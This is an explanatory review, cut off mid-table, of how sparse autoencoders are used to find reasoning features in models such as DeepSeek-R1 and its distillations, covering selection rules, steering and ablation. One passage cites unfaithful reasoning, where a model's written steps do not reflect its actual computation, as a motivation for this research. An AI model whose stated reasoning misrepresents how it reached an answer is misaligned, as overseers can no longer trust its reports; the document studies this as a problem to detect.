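# Sparse autoencoder features in reasoning models: what they explain, what they miss, and how far the findings transfer

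## Reasoning models and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few parts, called features. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, began using SAEs on language models in 2023. Since 2025 they have also applied SAEs to reasoning models, language models trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before the answer. They hope to find features that correspond to what the written steps seem to show, such as doubt about a result or a return to an earlier step.

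### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For every token it holds a list of numbers, the activation, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Each part computes something from the current numbers and adds the result to them, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

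The same loop produces the reasoning trace, which is the intermediate text before the final answer. The trace differs from the answer only in its position and, in models like DeepSeek-R1, in the pair of tags around it. A trace can help because each of its tokens becomes input for all later tokens, so the model can write down a partial result and use it again hundreds of tokens later.

### Full, distilled and prompted models

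The feature studies draw on three kinds of model, which acquired their reasoning in different ways.

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a full reasoning model. Its base model has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), of which 37 billion are active for any one token. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first describes a forerunner, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program scored each one for a correct final answer and the required layout. Training then made the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew much longer. In one trace, the model interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait.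 That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the start.

R1's training was longer than R1-Zero's. The model first learned from a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning, then learned to imitate about 800,000 selected samples, and then went through more reinforcement learning. Even in R1-Zero, habits like backtracking may not have come from the reward alone. Guo and colleagues note that the base model's pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and with it many reasoning traces, so reinforcement learning plausibly had existing reasoning patterns to select from.

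DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a distilled reasoning model, by training an open 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta to imitate 800,000 samples, without a reinforcement learning stage. About three quarters of the samples were reasoning problems. The distilled model writes "wait" because its training samples have the word at similar points, and no part of the distillation rewarded it for checking its work. It may well have learned to check its work too, but that needs separate evidence. Many feature studies use distilled models because an 8-billion-parameter model runs on a single graphics card, while the full R1 does not.

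An ordinary model can also reason if the prompt asks it to, as in the classic "Let's think step by step", but it tends to take few steps. Guo and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with R1 on 366 competition problems from 2024. GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens per problem and solved 24.7%, while R1 wrote 8,793 and solved 61.8%. They add that models like GPT-4o rarely backtrack or try a second approach.

Some studies have an ordinary model read reasoning instead of writing it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with two of Google's Gemma 3 models. In most experiments, they fed these models existing traces in 64-token pieces and recorded which features became active. A feature that is active when a model reads "wait" in a trace it didn't write may not be the one active when the model is about to abandon its own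 line of argument.

### The benchmarks

Four tests recur in this work:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. A year's two papers hold 30 problems, so a single problem moves a score by 3.3 percentage points.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, on the whole easier than AIME.
- GPQA Diamond asks multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level.
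- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, such as working out what percentage of a collection of thread spools is blue.

Guo and colleagues give these scores, in percent, for single attempts:

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 50.4 | 9.3 |
| MATH-500 | 97.3 | 89.1 | 74.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 49.0 | 49.9 |

The distilled model is far ahead of GPT-4o in mathematics and level with it in science, so a result about "reasoning" in that model is safest to read as a result about mathematics. The model's AIME score also rises from 50.4% to 80.0% when it answers each problem 64 times and the most common answer counts, so scores from studies that count attempts differently are not comparable.

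### How a sparse autoencoder works

The individual numbers in an activation are awkward things to study, because one number often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE looks for directions instead, that is, fixed patterns across all the numbers at once. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, write them in the standard form:

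f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation at one layer and one token. The encoder multiplies x by a grid of learned weights, W_enc, and adds a learned offset, b_enc, which gives one score per feature. The function σ turns negative scores into zero, and the resulting list of feature strengths is f. Each feature also has a direction d, a list as long as x, stored as one column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, then adds the results and a second offset, b_dec, to produce x̂, the reconstruction of x. The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary, which has many more features than x has numbers. In the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained on the 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation, x has 4,096 numbers and f has 65,536.

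With so many features to spend, copying x would be easy if all of them could be active at once, and the result would explain nothing. Training therefore has to balance accuracy against sparsity. Galichin and colleagues minimize this sum:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the strengths of all features, each multiplied by the length of its direction. Without that multiplication, training could lower the penalty just by making strengths tiny and directions long. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the reconstruction error. Neither term measures meaning, so training produces directions that compress activations well, and people work out afterward what each direction might stand for.

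The L1 penalty grows with the strength of active features as well as their number, so it pushes every strength below its proper value. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this with TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. They then train on reconstruction error alone. Google's recent SAEs use a third method, JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any strength below it to zero.

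In a small example, the activation is two numbers, x = (3, 4), and the dictionary has three features with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions as its weights, with all offsets at zero, so the scores are 3 for d₁, 4 for d₂, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for d₃. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the score of 5. The decoder then returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which reconstructs x exactly from a single feature.

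The same activation also equals exactly 3 of d₁ plus 4 of d₂. An L1 penalty with λ = 1 is 7 for that version and 5 for d₃ alone, so it also favors the single feature. But the sum of error and penalty is lowest when the strength of d₃ is 4.5, which is too low. The reconstruction is then (2.7, 3.6), which adds 0.25 in squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.5.

Now let the activation be (4, 3). The scores are 4, 3 and 4.8, so TopK again keeps d₃, and the copy is (2.88, 3.84). The squared error is 1.96. No active feature represents the leftover, (1.12, −0.84), so a researcher who looks only at the features will not see it.

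### L0 and variance explained

Two measures describe how well an SAE works. L0 is the number of features active at a token, usually averaged over many tokens. Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions reproduce. To compute it, one adds up the squared reconstruction errors, divides by the total squared error from always guessing the average activation, and subtracts the result from one.

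Suppose the miniature dictionary is applied to four activations: (3, 4), (4, 3), (5, 0) and (0, 5). With k = 1, it reconstructs all of them exactly except (4, 3), so the total squared error is 1.96. The average activation is (3, 3), and the squared distances from that average add up to 28. The dictionary therefore leaves 1.96 / 28, or 7%, of the variance unexplained and explains 93% at an L0 of 1.

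Real dictionaries do worse. The one from Galichin and colleagues has an L0 of 86, meaning roughly one feature in 760 is active, and explains 68.5% of the variance. Allowing more active features improves the reconstruction but makes each activation harder to interpret, so the two numbers need to be read together. Variance explained also treats every part of the activation as equally important. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) point out that this measure ignores how errors affect later layers. They also replace the real activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text.

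### Steering and ablation

Features would be only a descriptive vocabulary if researchers could not intervene on them. Steering adds a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model writes:

x' = x + γ · f_max · d

In this formula, x is the original activation, x' is the altered activation that the later layers receive, and d is the feature's direction from the decoder. The value f_max is the feature's maximum strength on a sample of reasoning text, and γ (gamma) is a multiplier that the researcher chooses. Scaling by f_max makes γ comparable across features, since some are naturally stronger than others. A negative γ moves the activation in the direction opposite to d.

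Galichin et al. and Ma et al. both steer with γ = 2, a large push. In the miniature example, d₁ reaches its greatest strength, 5, on the activation (5, 0). Steering (3, 4) along d₁ with γ = 2 adds 2 × 5 × (1, 0) and gives (13, 4), far from any of the four activations in the example. A change in the model's output after such a push shows that the direction can influence behavior, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does at its usual strength.

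Ablation instead removes a feature by setting its strength to zero, which subtracts its current contribution, fᵢ · dᵢ, from the activation. The size of the change depends on the token. Ablating d₃ at (3, 4) removes the whole activation, while ablating d₁ there changes nothing because TopK had already set its strength to zero. Steering with a negative γ would subtract the same amount whether or not the feature is active. Steering tests whether a feature is enough to produce a behavior, and ablation tests whether the behavior requires the feature.

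### The public dictionaries

Training an SAE can take activations from a billion tokens, so many researchers use SAEs that others have published. The full R1 has two, both from the interpretability company Goodfire, whose *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) presents them as the first public SAEs for a true reasoning model. Goodfire first uploaded the wrong file for one of them and replaced it on April 17, so results obtained with that SAE before then need rechecking.

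The Llama distillation has more than one SAE dictionary. Galichin and several co-authors work at AIRI, a research institute in Moscow, and their study produced the AIRI dictionary, which Ma and colleagues later reused. A team at Fudan University made another family, Llama Scope R1, with about 32,000 features per dictionary. The *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, dates this family to February 2025. For the smallest distillation, with 1.5 billion parameters, the research group EleutherAI offers a dictionary of about 65,000 features with k = 32. An exploratory project, *Do k-Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Thinking Patterns?*, applied it to GSM8K problems.

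The largest SAE collections cover models that never received R1-style training or had not yet received it. Google's Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models. *Qwen-Scope*, from Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), provides 14 groups of SAEs covering every layer of seven models.

| Dictionary | Model | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, general | DeepSeek-R1 | Goodfire's own reasoning dataset |
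| Goodfire, mathematics | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenR1-Math, a large set of mathematical reasoning |
| AIRI | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 1 billion tokens, half from chats (LMSYS-Chat-1M) and half from R1 traces (OpenThoughts-114k) |
| Llama Scope R1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | OpenR1-Math-220k, in one version mixed equally with general text (SlimPajama) |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Text like Gemma 3's pretraining data; for the chat versions, also user prompts with Gemma's own replies |
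| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, six of them base models | Qwen's in-house pretraining data |

The training text, listed in the last column, matters for any result that relies on these dictionaries, because an SAE learns features for whatever occurs often in that text. Half of the AIRI dictionary's text consists of long reasoning traces, so it had ample data for learning features for them. Google and the Qwen Team did not select their text for long reasoning, so if a search of their dictionaries finds no feature for backtracking, the dictionary may have missed something the model does represent.

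Another problem is that six of Qwen-Scope's seven models are base models, which have only been pretrained. Anyone who uses their features to study a finished Qwen reasoning model assumes that the features survive later training. This assumption looks reasonable for ordinary chat training, because McDougall and colleagues made their chat dictionaries by adjusting the pretraining ones, and they cite earlier work in which most features carried over. But long reinforcement learning on reasoning problems could change a model more.

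### Why look inside at all

A reasoning model writes out its steps in plain language, and reading them takes far less work than training an SAE, but the text may not match the computation that produces the answer. R1-Zero's training reward depended on the final answer and the layout, and did not constrain the steps in between. McDougall and colleagues list unfaithful reasoning, where the written steps don't reflect the model's computation, among the open problems they hope SAEs can help with, and Google DeepMind (2025) gave the same purpose when it announced the SAEs' release. Goodfire also hopes that such tools will eventually let developers strengthen or suppress a particular reasoning skill, or correct a particular failure, without harming the rest of the model.

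## How a feature comes to be called a reasoning feature

The AIRI dictionary has 65,536 features, too many to examine one by one, so a study of reasoning starts with a rule that cuts the dictionary down to a short list. As measurable stand-ins for reasoning, researchers have used a type of text, a list of words, a feature's effect on the next word, and labels for whole steps. A feature on the short list is still only a candidate reasoning feature, but nobody examines the features the rule leaves out.

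### Contrast with ordinary text

Researchers commonly compare text that contains reasoning with text that doesn't, and keep the features that are much more active in the reasoning text. Ma and colleagues used two sets of reasoning text: s1K-1.1, which has 1,000 hard mathematics problems with detailed reasoning, and a set of about 6,000 questions on many subjects, also with reasoning. Their ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection of general web text. They recorded each feature's highest activation in every 64-token piece of text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the averages for reasoning and ordinary text relative to the spread of the values, and kept the top 100 as candidates. They did this for one distilled reasoning model, using the AIRI dictionary, and for five ordinary models.

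Because only a feature's highest activation counts, a feature that is active at a single "therefore" can rank as high as one that stays active through a whole argument. Even the best candidates only moderately separate reasoning text from ordinary text. For Gemma 3 4B, Ma and colleagues also ranked features by the chance that a random piece of reasoning text activates the feature more strongly than a random piece of ordinary text. The top 100 features averaged 67%, while a feature that didn't distinguish the two would score 50%.

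Under this rule, anything that sets the two collections apart counts as reasoning, including subject matter, layout and tone. The s1K-1.1 problems are all mathematics and most web text is not, so a feature for equations could rank high. Web text also contains arguments, so a feature for drawing a conclusion from two facts might be active in both collections and rank low. The pieces are also too short to show some kinds of reasoning. A model that sees only 64 tokens can't return to a step from 500 tokens earlier, so a feature for doing so is unlikely to become active.

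In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning on each problem into a verbal process and a symbolic process. They take reasoning features from the verbal part and "formal" features from the symbolic part. They argue that the alternative, using good long traces, is costly and brings in many noisy features along with the useful ones. The split should keep features for mathematical notation from being counted as reasoning features. But it also assumes that the reasoning is in the sentences and not in the algebra, so a feature for choosing a good substitution could easily be classed as formal.

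### ReasonScore and its ten words

R1's traces are full of words that people use when they think aloud, and Galichin and colleagues hypothesize that these words mark the moments when the model is reasoning internally. To find the words, they compared R1's attempts at problems in the OpenThoughts-114k dataset with the reference solutions. They sorted words by how much more often R1 used them, cut the list where the differences leveled off, and dropped words that are common in books. They then chose ten by hand, guided partly by linguistic research on how people explore ideas in conversation: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another".

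The list involves some judgment calls. "But" is too common to pass the filter, and Galichin and colleagues put it back because earlier researchers treated it as a strong sign of reasoning. They count "But" and "Another" only with a capital letter, since the lowercase forms mostly occur in other contexts.

To test whether the words matter, they prevented the distilled Llama model from writing any of them while it was thinking. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 53.3% to 20.0%, or from 16 problems solved to 6. MATH-500 fell from 93.2% to 86.6% and GPQA Diamond from 50.0% to 41.9%. Banning the same number of random words lowered the scores less, to 48.6%, 89.4% and 48.5%, averaged over ten draws. So the model depends on these words, or on what it usually does after writing them. The test doesn't show that its reasoning is concentrated at them, because banning words like "but" and "therefore" also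 removes ordinary ways of stating an argument.

The next step is to find features that are active around the words. Galichin and colleagues take a window of two tokens before each word and three after it, because a feature involved in a change of course should be active as the model approaches the word and as it continues past it. They compute the score on 10 million tokens from OpenThoughts-114k, so the distilled model is reading R1's traces here and not writing its own. The score for feature i is:

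ReasonScoreᵢ = [μᵢ(R) / Σⱼ μⱼ(R)] · Hᵢ^α − μᵢ(O) / Σⱼ μⱼ(O)

R is the set of tokens inside the windows, O is the set of all other tokens, and μᵢ is the feature's average activation over a set. Dividing by the sum over all features j turns each average into a share. The score is the feature's share of all activation near the ten words, reduced by the factor Hᵢ^α, minus its share everywhere else.

Hᵢ is an entropy, a measure of how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words:

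Hᵢ = −(1 / log 10) · Σᵣ pᵢ(r) log pᵢ(r)

Here pᵢ(r) is the feature's average strength near word r, divided by the sum of those averages over all ten words. H is 1 if the feature is equally strong near every word and 0 if it is active near only one. The exponent α sets how much H matters, and Galichin and colleagues use 0.7.

In an invented example, feature A is equally active near all ten words, while feature B is more active overall but mostly near "wait".

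| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activation near the ten words | 0.30% | 0.50% |
| Share of activation elsewhere | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Spread over the words | 10% at each | 91% at "wait", 1% at each of the others |
| H | 1 | 0.22 |
| H^0.7 | 1 | 0.34 |
| ReasonScore | 0.30 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.25% | 0.50 × 0.34 − 0.05 = 0.12% |

Without the entropy factor, B would score 0.45% and A 0.25%. With it, A scores about twice as high as B. If B were active near "wait" but not near any of the other nine words, its H would be 0 and its score would be −0.05%, no matter how strongly it activated near "wait".

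The entropy factor sensibly penalizes features that merely detect one word, but it would equally penalize a feature for switching methods in a model that always marks the switch with "Alternatively". The subtraction at the end counts all activity away from the ten words against a feature, so one that stays active through a page of careful algebra will score poorly. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their vocabulary may not capture every reasoning pattern, and that the window size and α need more testing.

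### From 200 candidates to 46

The scores fall smoothly, with no obvious cutoff. Galichin and colleagues took the top 0.3%, about 200 features, partly because they could read that many by hand. For each feature, they looked at the passages where it was active and the tokens it made more likely. They kept a feature if it met three conditions: the same concept was reliably present whenever the feature was active, the feature was active in varied reasoning tasks, and the tokens it promoted were related to reasoning.

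That left 46 features, or 0.07% of the dictionary. Galichin and colleagues describe three kinds of behavior among them: uncertainty (hesitation and provisional statements), exploration (weighing several possibilities), and reflection (going back over earlier steps). They say the activity of the other 154 features was too ambiguous to classify with confidence, but don't claim that those features have nothing to do with reasoning.

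They also steered the model with each of the 46 features at a range of positive and negative strengths, and had GPT-4o describe how the output changed and sort the features into groups. These groups don't always match the labels given by hand. GPT-4o put feature 61104, their example of uncertainty, in a group for conceptual depth and elaboration. It put feature 25953, an example of exploration, under self-correction and backtracking, and feature 46691, an example of reflection, under handling of edge cases.

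Both labels could be right, since one describes the text where a feature is active and the other describes what the model does when the feature is strengthened. A name like "uncertainty feature" would then cover only part of what is known about the feature.

### Choosing features by the words they promote

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, select features by their effect on the model's output. They argue that a feature's activity is the wrong measure when the aim is to control a model, because a feature may be strongly active at "wait" and still do nothing when someone strengthens it. They trained their own 65,536-feature dictionary on the last layer of each of two models, the Llama distillation and Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-8B.

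They first picked five reasoning strategies and found typical words for each. One of them read through 100 Qwen3-8B answers to old AIME problems and collected 50 passages per strategy, which took three to four hours in total. They then listed the most frequent words in those passages and kept the ones that seemed characteristic:

| Strategy | Words |
|---|---|
| Problem understanding (restating or clarifying the question) | problem, question, statement, reads, says |
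| Procedural planning (setting out a subtask or plan) | let, need, planning, decomposition |
| Backtracking (finding an earlier mistake and correcting it or going back) | earlier, previous, initial, back |
| Multi-perspective verification (checking a result by another method or on specific cases) | another, example, case, approach |
| Hypothesis reasoning (trying out an assumption) | maybe, perhaps, assume, suppose, if |

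The exact choice of words may not matter much. For problem understanding, Fang and colleagues replaced the list with words such as "asks", "given" and "clarify", which three other language models had suggested, and still found the features they were looking for. They tried this for only one of the five strategies.

The selection then uses logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. The model computes logits by multiplying the final residual stream by a grid of weights called the unembedding matrix. Multiplying a feature's direction by the same matrix shows how much the feature raises or lowers each token's logit. Suppose a feature has direction (0.6, 0.8), and the matrix has the column (1, 1) for "another" and (1, −1) for "the". For each unit of strength, the feature adds 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 to the logit of "another" and 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2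 to the logit of "the".

One matrix multiplication gives these numbers for the whole dictionary, without running the model on any text. Fang and colleagues look at the ten tokens each feature raises most, and keep the feature if at least two are strategy words with a contribution above 0.1. That leaves 143 features for the Llama distillation and 357 for Qwen3-8B.

Fang and colleagues then test the remaining features by steering. They take 50 partly written answers to AIME problems and let the model continue each one for 512 tokens, once normally and once with the feature added. GPT-4o judges whether the steered continuation shows the strategy more clearly than the normal one, and a feature's rating is the share of problems on which it does. They use the highest-rated feature for that strategy.

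This rule defines reasoning as what a model writes when it uses one of five strategies. The first stage doesn't depend on when a feature is normally active, so a feature that promotes "another" and "approach" passes even if it is rarely active in reasoning traces. The rule also misses any feature that affects the output through later layers without directly promoting a strategy word.

That second gap affects how to read another result from Fang and colleagues. In Qwen3-8B, they found very few such features in early layers (0 to 11) and many in late ones (23 to 35), and they take this as a sign that abstract reasoning concepts are mainly in the deeper layers. But dozens of layers separate an early feature from the output, and the matrix multiplication skips all of them. The count would probably be low in early layers even if they held many features that matter for reasoning.

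Fang and colleagues also tested their first stage against ReasonScore. They used ReasonScore to pick the same number of features from the same dictionaries and measured how many could successfully steer a strategy:

| Model | Picked by output words | Picked by ReasonScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama distillation (143 features) | 61% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B (357 features) | 52% | 27% |

The margins of error are 8 points or less, so the gap is real. But the test favors selection by output words because it measures whether a feature changes what the model writes, while ReasonScore was designed to find features that are active at certain moments. Even so, 39% of the features picked by output words in the Llama distillation also failed the test.

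### One activation per step

The methods described so far use dictionaries trained on the activations of single tokens. Some researchers think the token is the wrong unit, since the same word can play different roles in different places. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead train their dictionary on one activation per reasoning step. Their main model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest in its family of distilled reasoning models, and they repeat part of the work on Qwen3-8B.

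They had the model answer 500 training problems from the MATH dataset and split each trace at the line breaks into steps of roughly a sentence each. They used the activation at each line break to represent the step before it. They gave the dictionary only 2,048 features because they expected reasoning behaviors to be much less varied than language in general.

The training uses no word list, so the features have to be named separately. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 label every step as reflection (rechecking earlier work), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other. They then looked at which features were most active for each label and checked the result in several ways.

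The feature directions for reflection and for backtracking form fairly tight clusters on a two-dimensional map, while those for other steps are scattered. The clusters are clearest in the middle-to-late layers. Reflection and backtracking are easy to distinguish from other steps but overlap a good deal with each other, so the dictionary is better evidence for one general "reconsidering" behavior than for two separate ones.

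The labels are more closely tied to vocabulary than the method might suggest. As a check, Zhang and colleagues also labeled the steps by word matching, treating terms such as "Wait", "verify" and "hold on" as signs of reflection and "Alternatively" and "another approach" as signs of backtracking. The results matched the labels from each language model on more than 85% of steps, and Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that the labels are reliable. The agreement also means that a short word list can nearly reproduce the labels, although the percentage includes steps that both methods called "other", and agreement on reflection alone could be lower.

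The strongest evidence comes from intervention. Zhang and colleagues averaged the features specific to reflection into one direction, then removed or amplified the part of the activation along it at the end of each step. On AIME 2025 problems, the distilled model normally wrote 90.5 reflection steps. The count fell to 58.6 at the strongest suppression and rose to 166.9 at the strongest amplification, with intermediate settings in between. The same directions also worked outside mathematics, on GPQA Diamond and on KnowLogic, a test of commonsense and logical reasoning:

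| Steps | Suppressed | Normal | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, GPQA Diamond | 45.4 | 53.2 | 62.8 |
| Backtracking, GPQA Diamond | 6.5 | 11.8 | 20.3 |
| Reflection, KnowLogic | 26.0 | 35.6 | 51.0 |
| Backtracking, KnowLogic | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9.4 |

Since the reflection direction is an average over several features, these results support a group of features and not any single one.

Zhang and colleagues also found features for confidence, a behavior that has no obvious vocabulary. They searched for the features that, when added to the activations, most concentrate the model's next-token probabilities on a few options. Adding the resulting direction cut reflection steps on AIME 2025 from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem. When they adjusted the mix of the top three confidence features for each problem,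 accuracy rose by up to 4.66 points, and the model used up to 13.7% fewer tokens.

Like selection by output words, the confidence search ranks features by their effect on the output. Instead of a word list, it uses next-token entropy, which can be calculated from the probabilities the model already produces. But low entropy is a narrow measure of confidence, because a model can assign high probability to its next token and still get the problem wrong.

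### A step-level dictionary that rebuilds text

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) departs further from the usual design. It uses two small ordinary models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, and worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems. The encoder starts as a copy of the language model and compresses the earlier steps and the current one into a sparse list of feature strengths. The decoder, another copy, must reconstruct the current step from the earlier steps and this list. Because the decoder already has the earlier steps, the list only needs to contain what the current step adds.

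Yang and colleagues tested what the features contain by training small networks, called probes, to predict properties of a step from its features. They compared the results with those of the same kind of probe trained on token-level dictionary features, combined across all tokens in the step, and with a baseline that always gives the most common or average answer.

| Property of the step | Baseline | Token-level | Step-level, Qwen | Step-level, Llama |
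|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, GSM8K (accuracy) | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| Correctness, MATH-500 (accuracy) | 70.7% | 86.9% | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Fits logically with earlier steps, MATH-500 (accuracy) | 55.1% | 67.4% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| Length, GSM8K (error in tokens) | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The large improvement on length is weak evidence about reasoning, because the decoder has to write out the step from these features, so they must contain its length. The results on correctness are more interesting but more mixed, and on MATH-500 the token-level dictionary does slightly better.

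Yang and colleagues conclude that language models partly know whether a step is correct while they are generating it. Their setup gives only weak support for that, because the encoder takes the finished step as input before it produces the features. The encoder was also trained further after it was copied, so its features may not match anything in the original model.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the features leave out the earlier steps. They took the features of a step from one problem, gave them to the decoder with the context of another problem, and had three language models rate how well the resulting text avoided repeating the first problem's background. The ratings averaged between 4.91 and 4.99 out of 5. However, they instructed the judges to rate even incoherent text highly if it didn't repeat the background. The test can therefore rule out leakage but can't show that the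 features carry the content of the step.

This dictionary also yields different kinds of behavior. Yang and colleagues used a program to find text patterns that predict when each feature is active, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro to name the patterns. On GSM8K, 40.4% of the Llama patterns fell under "reasoning", compared with 20% of the Qwen patterns. Other categories included calculation and final resolution. Yang and colleagues don't single out reflection or backtracking. The features also aren't very sparse. At a typical step, 29% are active in the Qwen version and 16% in the Llama version, compared with about 0.13% at a typical token in the AIRI dictionary.

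The only result on a reasoning model comes from using the probe to weight votes. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a larger distilled model, answer each problem 16 times, and weighted each answer's vote by the probe's estimate of how likely it was to be correct. This raised the AIME 2024 score from 86.7% to 90.0%, a difference of one problem, and did not change the scores on AIME 2025 or MATH-500.

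### How far the methods could disagree

Nothing guarantees that two of these rules will pick the same features from the same dictionary. The table below applies three of them to four invented features:

| Invented feature | Contrast | ReasonScore | Output words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on equations | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Active only at "wait", and promotes "wait" | Likely | No | No |
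| Active near many of the ten words, but affects the output only through later layers | Likely | Likely | No |
| Promotes "suppose" and "assume", and is equally active in reasoning and ordinary text | No | Unlikely | Yes |

Although "wait" is the best-known word in R1's traces, ReasonScore rejects the feature in the second row because of the entropy factor. Selection by output words also rejects it, because "wait" is on none of the five strategy lists, not even the one for backtracking. The two vocabularies share only "another", "maybe" and "perhaps", plus "let" if it counts as a match for "let me".

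Researchers also use different labels. Galichin and colleagues classify a step that begins "Alternatively, another approach would be" as exploration, while Zhang and colleagues classify it as backtracking. Fang and colleagues would probably call it multi-perspective verification, and they reserve "backtracking" for going back to fix a mistake. Two studies that both report a backtracking feature may therefore have found different things.

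Published measurements of overlap cover only closely related selection rules. Ma and colleagues compared the top 100 features under three versions of the contrast rule, for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and found that the lists largely coincide. This suggests that the choice of statistic matters little, but it doesn't test the choice of text, because all three versions use the same two collections.

Fang and colleagues' test of ReasonScore doesn't include a count of the features shared by the two lists, but the success rates set a rough upper limit. For the Llama distillation, about 87 of the 143 features picked by output words passed the steering test and 56 failed. Of the 143 picked by ReasonScore, about 47 passed and 96 failed. If a feature gets the same result on either list, the lists can share at most 47 passes and 56 failures, or 103 features in all, so at least 40 of the 143 on each list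 must be different. The same calculation for Qwen3-8B gives at most 267 shared features out of 357. The true overlap could be far lower, or even zero.

In one case, the overlap between two studies' feature lists would be easy to count. Ma and colleagues applied the contrast rule to the AIRI dictionary, from which Galichin and colleagues also took their 200 candidates, so each feature has the same number in both studies. Neither study reports how many features the lists share. Two random lists of 100 and 200 features from that dictionary would share 0.3 features on average, so even five in common would be far more than expected by chance.

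## Whether the features follow the reasoning or its wording

In a reasoning trace, the reasoning and its usual wording occur together. A feature that tracks the model's doubt about a result is therefore active in many of the same places as a feature that only detects the word "wait", and a selection rule can easily confuse the two. Ma and colleagues try to separate them using texts that have the wording without the reasoning and texts that have the reasoning without the wording.

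They count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- Reasoning specificity: the feature is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
- Non-spurious correlation: the feature stays inactive on text that has the phrases of reasoning, such as "therefore", but no reasoning.
- Semantic invariance: the feature stays active when someone rewrites the text in a different tone or vocabulary and keeps the logic the same.

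They select candidate features by comparing reasoning traces with ordinary text, which covers the first criterion. They then use token injection to test the second criterion, and search for counterexamples to test both the second and third.

### Inserting a feature's top tokens

Token injection relies on the assumption that three extra words can't turn web text into reasoning. If inserting them activates the feature, the feature is probably responding to the words.

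For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues find the tokens on which it is most active on average in the reasoning traces, along with the most activating pairs and triples of tokens. They then compare 500 ordinary 64-token texts with 500 texts of the same length that contain some of those tokens. They try eight ways of inserting the tokens. In some, they put three tokens at the start, scatter them through the text or replace random words with them. In others, they insert whole pairs or triples, or add the words that usually come before a token.

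The measure is again Cohen's d, this time between the texts with and without insertions:

d = (mean activation with insertions − mean activation without) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation measures how far single values typically lie from their own group's average. Suppose a feature's highest activation averages 2.0 in the untouched texts and 3.2 in the altered ones, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups. Then d is (3.2 − 2.0) / 1.5 = 0.8, conventionally considered a large effect. Because d is relative to the spread, researchers can use it to compare features with very different strengths.

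Each feature's class depends on the most effective of the eight methods. These are the thresholds, with the counts for the R1 distillation of Llama, the only reasoning model in the study:

| Class | d | Candidates, mathematics problems (s1K-1.1) | Candidates, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
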